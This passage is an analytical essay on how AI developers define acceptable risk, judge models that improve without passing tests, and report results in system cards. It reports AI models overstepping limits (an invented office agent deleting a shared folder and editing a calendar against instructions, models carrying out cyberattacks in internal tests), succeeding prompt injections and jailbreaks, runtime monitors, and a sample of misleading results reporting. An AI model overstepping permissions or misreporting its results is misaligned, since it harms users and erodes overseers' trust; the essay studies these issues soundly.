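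The framework defines how severe a harm must be to count, but not how likely it may be. If the advisory group estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a disaster that kills thousands, it could comply with the rule whether or not it called that risk sufficiently small. Staff must set an efficacy threshold as the pass criterion for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't automatically block release when a safeguard misses its threshold.

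OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU Code and a Californian law, covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It refers to the scale and probability of harm and requires safety margins, such as OpenAI's practice of treating a model as over a threshold when the company can't rule that out. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. If OpenAI accepts the risk, it records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. That record could work like a time-limited approval if somebody checks the conditions. But this framework doesn't give a figure for acceptable risk either.

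GPT-6 Astra was a hard test of these rules because it was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. On 1 September, it announced that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

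OpenAI restricted access in proportion to the danger. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. A programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, would follow. Everyone else would get a version that refuses such requests, and OpenAI applied a stricter refusal policy to accounts it considered higher-risk.

Restricting access doesn't stop the model itself from overstepping while it works for a harmless user. OpenAI relied on Astra's training and on monitors that stop suspicious actions to address that hazard. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

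Giving the most dangerous abilities to the fewest people is a sensible response to a Critical rating, and OpenAI accepted delay and inconvenience to do it. Outsiders still can't check the conclusion, because the announcement contains neither an estimate of the remaining risk nor the level OpenAI would accept. The restriction also depends on the safeguards that enforce it. If a jailbreak works on ordinary accounts, many more people could get the help reserved for testers.

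### How the published frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

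They looked for three connected parts. A risk tolerance is the most risk the company will accept. A risk threshold is a measurable sign of danger, such as a capability score. A control threshold is how well the safeguards must work once the model crosses the risk threshold. The company should show that meeting the control threshold keeps the risk within the tolerance, as the calculation that gave 0.67% did for the hospital model.

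| What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| A defined risk tolerance | Best score 22% (Meta), then 16% (OpenAI) and 13% (xAI) |
| A tolerance that combines probability and severity | None; best score 10% |
| A numerical control threshold for safeguards against misuse | None above 10% |
| Reasoning that links both thresholds to the tolerance | Best score 50% (Google DeepMind); OpenAI and Meta 25%; six companies 10% or less |
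| A clear policy to halt if the safeguards fall short | Four companies at 50%; the other eight at 25% or less |

When an evaluation improves without passing, the weakest results matter most. A company can't miss a numerical control threshold, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, if it never set one, and without a stated tolerance for risk, nobody can calculate whether a miss matters. xAI came closest to giving a numerical tolerance. It set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse, but gave no acceptable probability.

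A simple count of policies is more favourable. METR found that nine of the same twelve companies set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but many of those conditions are loosely worded. xAI, for example, "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, and its halt policy still received one of the four highest scores.

The scores measure companies' documents rather than their practice, so a company with careful internal practice and a vague document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria can't detect a threshold set too high, and they describe the benchmark as aspirational and the scoring as partly subjective. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, one of those scored. The precise percentages therefore matter less than the finding that no company published a probability of severe harm that it would accept. Anthropic's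 scores are also out of date because it replaced its policy in February 2026.

### Anthropic's new rule and comparison with competitors

Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2, paired each capability threshold with safeguards meant to reduce risk to acceptable levels, and committed the company to pausing training if necessary. Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's policy page describes it as a comprehensive rewrite built on Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are plans for safety work. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) report that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

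Whether Anthropic pauses can therefore depend on how well its rivals are doing, even if the danger from its own model is the same. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's old policy already allowed weaker safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, because the added risk from Anthropic "would be small". OpenAI has a similar clause with stricter conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, find that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to show this.

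The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. A pause may even do harm if it lets a less careful company take the lead. ALARP accounts for the first point, because a competitor's unprotected model reduces how much risk an extra safeguard would remove. The hospital calculation does too, because it counts only attacks that would not otherwise have succeeded.

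This reasoning causes trouble when every developer uses it. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and either model alone would lead to one more hospital attack a year. Each company can claim that its own release adds almost nothing because the other company's model is available. Both release, and the attack happens without being counted in either company's estimate. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer slows that decline, but OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards as the least careful company weakens its own. If developers pause only when they have a significant lead, none of them will pause in a close race.

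A competitor's model justifies recalculating how much a safeguard achieves, but it is a poor reason to accept a risk above the developer's own limit, especially when the competitor can make the same argument. A developer that relies on the comparison should publish its estimate with and without the competitor's model.

### Comparison with the previous model

A developer may also argue for releasing a new model because it is safer than the one people already use. This argument is strong if the new model replaces the old one. In the hospital case, the best guess was 0.6 attacks a year for the old model and 0.03 for the new one, so holding the new model back would leave people exposed to a much larger risk.

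However, if the old model stays available, the new model's risk adds to the old one's. The 0.03 also holds only if the new model is no more capable than the old one and attracts no more attackers. The old risk may never have been acceptable, or may have been acceptable only because no cheap safeguard existed at the time. The developer also has other choices, such as withdrawing the old model or releasing the new one with an extra safeguard.

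In METR's example framework, a developer can skip the full reassessment otherwise due every six months if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk. This is reasonable if the comparison model went through a full assessment and its risk was acceptable.

Astra shows why a lower failure rate is not enough for this comparison. It did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of OpenAI's behaviour tests, but it was much more capable of carrying out a cyberattack. OpenAI was right to require stronger safeguards for Astra instead of treating its better behaviour as enough reason to accept the risk.

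## Writing the result in system cards and risk reports

After a developer decides whether to accept the remaining risk, it still has to describe the result in a form readers can check. This is hard to do well when a model improved without passing, because every statement in the report can be true even if the developer leaves out that the model missed the standard.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a 28-item checklist for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point for each item it satisfies fully and half a point for each item where it meets only a stated minimum. About half of the items are relevant to partial results.

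The developer should give the scores that would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and say whether it chose them before the test. In one of the standard's invented examples, a score below 60%, the score of human novices, is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. A higher score is weak evidence that the model has it, and more tests are needed. A developer that had published this rule couldn't present a score of 65% as reassuring just because the previous model scored 75%.

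The developer should report the number of questions, how it chose them if it used only part of a test, the number of runs, and a measure of uncertainty such as a 95% confidence interval.

The developer should state which model version was tested and which safeguards were on, so that readers can tell whether a comparison between models is fair.

If a model graded the answers, the developer should report whether people checked its grades. In the standard's example, experts regraded 192 of 1,920 answers.

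McCaslin and colleagues prefer human experts as the baseline. They warn of a "ratcheting" effect when developers compare a model only with other models, because each new model can look unremarkable beside the last while absolute ability keeps rising.

The developer should state its conclusion about the risk, how that conclusion affected its decisions, and which results would have changed the conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered those results in advance with someone credible. If no result could have changed the conclusion, the improvement did not affect it. Other items cover how long the safety team had to consider the results before release and whether anyone disagreed about what they meant.

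STREAM measures the quality of the reporting rather than the tests, so a report on a dangerous model with badly designed tests could get full marks. The first version covers only question-and-task benchmarks in chemistry and biology, so a developer reporting on misbehaviour or safeguards has to adapt it and add some parts. None of the 28 items covers who accepted the remaining risk or when that decision expires.

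### What four developers publish

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, but none specified a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusion.

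Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so readers could see that it did somewhat better than its predecessors, but not whether its abilities were dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind printed labelled confidence intervals for a virology test. Its reports may have changed since June 2025.

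The same virology test shows how the answer format can hide a change between models. OpenAI asked its models to pick a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that the model's ability had not grown. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran its recommended version, in which a model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio had not yet published that recommendation when OpenAI wrote the report.

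Newer documents still omit some counts and intervals. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives results as rates rounded to two decimal places, without intervals. It reports a violation rate of 0.00 on several thousand harmful requests. If there were 3,000 requests, any number of failures from 0 to 14 would round to 0.00, and the 95% upper bound could be anywhere from 0.10% to 0.73%. OpenAI's Astra card gives intervals for its fixed set of hostile prompts, but neither intervals nor trial counts for its workplace test.

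Pass criteria for behaviour are even harder to find. OpenAI says it tests Astra without outside safeguards to make sure the model's own behaviour "meets our safety bar", but gives no figure for the bar. xAI gives no criterion for its behaviour tests either. In one test, Grok 4.20 went along with 30% of explicitly malicious tasks. xAI says the model "refuses most requests" and that the company will explore further protections. In another, 33% of prompt injections succeeded. xAI says its training greatly improves robustness, but the table includes no earlier model or version without that training for comparison.

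xAI does report a result that got worse. When the operator's instructions encouraged misuse, the violation rate rose from 16% for Grok 4 to 32% for Grok 4.20, which xAI attributes to the new model following such instructions more closely. The text and the tables don't always agree, however. xAI writes that the model did worse than people on a test of genetic cloning problems, but the table gives 67% for the model and 60% for people. This error makes the model look less capable than it is, which is the more dangerous direction in a capability test.

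OpenAI is more explicit than xAI about what it did not test. In one OpenAI test, an agent finds a message board full of instructions to misbehave. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and took none of the specified harmful actions. OpenAI adds that its measurements don't capture contact between agents working for the same user in the same Codex set-up, which it had seen happen internally. Naming a specific gap like this helps readers much more than a general warning that no test is complete. xAI also offers Grok 4.20 as a team of agents, but it tested dangerous abilities only on a single agent and doesn't discuss what the team might add.

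The companies also justify their decisions differently. xAI concludes overall that, with safeguards, the model does not "pose significantly more risk than prior generations of models", which is only a comparison with a baseline. OpenAI relies on its rule that safeguards must sufficiently minimise severe harm.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers all of the company's activities, including models that only its staff use. Anthropic concludes that its continued development and deployment pass "a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial work. This is a real reason, but the summary gives no figures for either the costs or the benefits, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. For each category of risk, Anthropic commits to assessing both the risk its models add to the risk from other companies' systems and the risk if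 every developer had similar models and practices. The second assessment is valuable because a competitor's carelessness can't make Anthropic's own risk look smaller in it.

### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic's February report rates four categories of catastrophic risk in words:

| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
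| Automated research speeds up dangerously | Very low |
| People with limited resources make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups make new types of weapon | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

The summary gives no probability for any of these phrases. In the chapter on sabotage, Anthropic describes two reference situations. It would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything they did. It would consider it "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Readers can see from these situations what drives the rating, but not what probability "very low" stands for.

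Undefined words can hide disagreement about the size of a risk. In 1951, an official US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

The same can happen with Anthropic's ratings. Suppose one reader takes "very low" to mean a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year and "low" to mean 1 in 1,000, while another takes them to mean 1 in 100 and 1 in 20. If a rating then rises from "very low" to "low", the first reader's new estimate (1 in 1,000) is still a tenth of the second reader's estimate before the rise (1 in 100).

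Anthropic has not used "low" and "very low" consistently. In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it wrote that its overall assessment "remains that risk is low" for alignment, meaning the risk from a model's own misbehaviour. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 stated that the company had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low" alignment risk. If each term had a published range, one of these statements would be clearly wrong. Without published ranges, the writers may have meant much the same thing by both terms.

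A reported risk level can also stay the same while the risk rises. In a report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 uses a similar phrase, as does the Opus 5 assessment that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 5*. Readers learn that the risk went up but not how close it came to the top of the "very low" range.

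Anthropic raised the misalignment rating to "low" in its second Risk Report, in August. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The incidents explain why the rating rose, but not why it rose to "low" in particular. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog rud.is, describes the rating for automated research as unchanged at "low", although it was "very low" in February. Perhaps the blogger left out a "very", an easy mistake when nothing depends on the difference between the two ratings.

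The rating also doesn't show how strong the evidence is, so a "very low" based on a small survey looks the same as one based on thousands of trials. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its February rating for automated research mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because most of its tests of autonomy were saturated.

A developer can fix most of this with a short table of ranges. The UN's climate panel, for example, defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10%. An AI developer would need much lower ranges for catastrophes, and would have to specify the harm and the period. It could define "low" as a probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year for an event that kills more than 1,000 people. If it can't defend a range that narrow, it can publish a wider one. Readers would then know how uncertain the developer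 is, which they can't tell from the word "low" alone.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company in each area, using their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. The Risk Assessment area has six indicators: tests of dangerous abilities, how hard the testers tried to draw those abilities out, trials of how much a model helps people, independent review of the tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for finding flaws.

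| Company | Risk Assessment grade |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | C+ |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | F |

OpenAI came first among the three companies with a C+, for its broader set of tests and more varied outside testing. The recommendations are more useful than the grades for judging a partial result. The institute advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make theirs measurable. It criticises xAI for having no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Without one, a missed criterion need not affect release, even if the system card reports it clearly.

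The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't cover the Astra card or Anthropic's August report. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the seven experts agreed on a C+ or split between B and D. Much of the evidence is what companies publish, plus a survey that only five of the nine answered, so a company that tests carefully in private would get a poor grade. The index is a reasonable guide to which companies take risk assessment seriously, but readers can't use a C+ to judge whether any particular claim about a model is true.

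### Keeping the record correct

Developers find mistakes after publication, so a system card needs a change log. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a good one. It gives the old and new values of a corrected benchmark score, 70.7% and 70.6%. It also records that Anthropic changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models" in a commitment about models above a certain capability, to match its original promise. Adding a word can narrow a commitment, and readers would probably have missed this change without the log.

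Corrections to test conditions matter as much as corrections to scores. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) corrected "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget", which changes what the result means even though the score stays the same.

OpenAI's correction of Astra's misconfigured health tests is less complete. OpenAI put a dated notice in the change log and above the table. On the benchmark for clinicians, the corrected score is 64.7, compared with 60.5 for Sol. But the notice doesn't include the old scores, so a reader who sees only the current version can't tell whether the mistake raised or lowered Astra's scores.

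The table is easy to check because OpenAI prints the raw scores and the average length of the answers alongside the adjusted scores. Astra's raw score was 68.2, and its answers averaged 3,185 characters. The penalty is 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, so Astra loses about 3.5 points, which gives the published score of 64.7.

OpenAI also removed a chart from its section on metagaming "to reduce confusion". Removing a misleading chart is sensible, but a link to the earlier version would let readers judge for themselves. Anthropic corrected an outside organisation's findings in the Mythos Preview card and listed the affected sections, but did not say what changed in them. But when OpenAI updated its alignment tests, it kept the original results in the main text and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, so readers can tell a change in the model from a change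 in the test.

When a criterion changes, the report also needs to give the result under both the old and new versions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic raised one of its thresholds and called the change a clarification. If that is right, the finding that Opus 4.8 falls short of the new threshold doesn't show whether it reached the old one.

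Sometimes the risk claim turns out to be wrong. In August, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been missing for eleven months from platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in February. It therefore changed its February rating for known types of weapon from "very low" to "low". It is good practice to correct an old rating as well as issue a new one.

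The gap was in a part of the company's operations that a system card for the public product could easily omit. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* explains that three sets of rules, including the EU's Code of Practice, require developers to report on the safeguards on internal use and its residual risks.

A developer should also specify in advance what would reopen a claim. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy, as quoted by gentic.news, if Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any in its latest Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis. The same article relays an allegation that Anthropic failed to do this for Mythos Preview. The dispute depends on what counts as public deployment, so a developer should define the terms of such a condition clearly enough for outsiders to tell when it applies.

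### A specimen entry

The following entry is for the invented office agent that failed 3 of 500 tasks. The details of the failures, the second test and the trial release are also invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | We set this on 12 January, before testing. The agent must do something the user has not permitted in fewer than 1% of tasks, shown with 95% confidence. |
| Counts | The new model failed 3 of 500 tasks (0.6%). The previous model, which we ran again at the same settings, failed 60 of 500 other tasks of the same kind (12%). |
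| Interval | The new model's failure rate is between 0.2% and 1.5% (one-sided 95% limits). The reduction is 11.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 14.3. |
| Verdict | The model is clearly better but has not passed. The result is inconclusive, because the 1% limit lies inside the interval. |
| Remaining failures | Twice, the agent changed a colleague's calendar after the user had told it not to. Once, it deleted a shared folder. |
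| Coverage | Each task was different and contained a temptation to overstep. We ran each once, on the release version at its highest reasoning setting, without a monitor. Two people read every transcript. In a second test, the new model had no failures in 3,000 ordinary tasks sampled from customers' past work. We did not test tasks longer than an hour or malicious instructions in web pages and emails. |
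| Residual-risk claim | In a trial of at most 20,000 tasks a month, the agent will take no more than about 26 unpermitted actions a month. We assume that at most 2% of tasks contain a temptation like those in the test. During the trial, the agent can't browse the web, use email, spend money or work for more than an hour, and customers can recover deleted files for 30 days. |
| Decision | On 2 March, the chief risk officer accepted this risk for the trial only, for which our limit is 30 such actions a month. The head of testing disagreed and wanted more test runs first. General release requires a pass. |
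| Expiry | The approval ends on 2 June. It ends earlier if we change the model, lift any of the restrictions, or find more than 30 unpermitted actions in a month. By 2 June, we will run 1,500 more tasks. The model will pass if it has failed no more than 10 of the full 2,000. |

The figure of 26 combines the upper bounds from the two tests:

20,000 × (2% × 1.5% + 98% × 0.1%) ≈ 26

About three-quarters of this total comes from ordinary tasks. The model never failed on them, but 3,000 trials without a failure can't show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Since the calculation uses two 95% bounds, the developer can claim only 90% confidence in the total, even if the 2% assumption is right. The final pass limit is 10 failures instead of the usual 12 because the model gets a second chance to pass.

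A developer could describe the same results like this:

> Our new model is 20 times safer than its predecessor. Across 3,500 test tasks, it stayed within users' permissions 99.9% of the time, and even on the hardest tasks its failure rate was within our 1% limit. The few remaining failures were minor. We assess the residual risk as very low and are now releasing the model to customers.

Every number in this version is correct, but a reader would come away believing that the model had passed.

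| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "20 times safer" | The failure rate fell by a factor of 20 on one stress test. Nobody measured how much harm fell. |
| "Across 3,500 test tasks … 99.9%" | This pools 3,000 ordinary tasks with the 500 hard ones, so the 0.6% failure rate on hard tasks disappears. |
| "within our 1% limit" | The criterion required 95% confidence. The measured rate is below 1%, but the upper bound is 1.5%. |
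| "minor" | One of the three failures was the deletion of a shared folder. |
| "very low" | The developer gives no range, type of harm or period. |
| "available to customers" | The approval covers only a restricted three-month trial. |
| Nothing on gaps, dissent or expiry | Readers can't tell what the developer left untested, who accepted the risk, who objected, or when the decision ends. |
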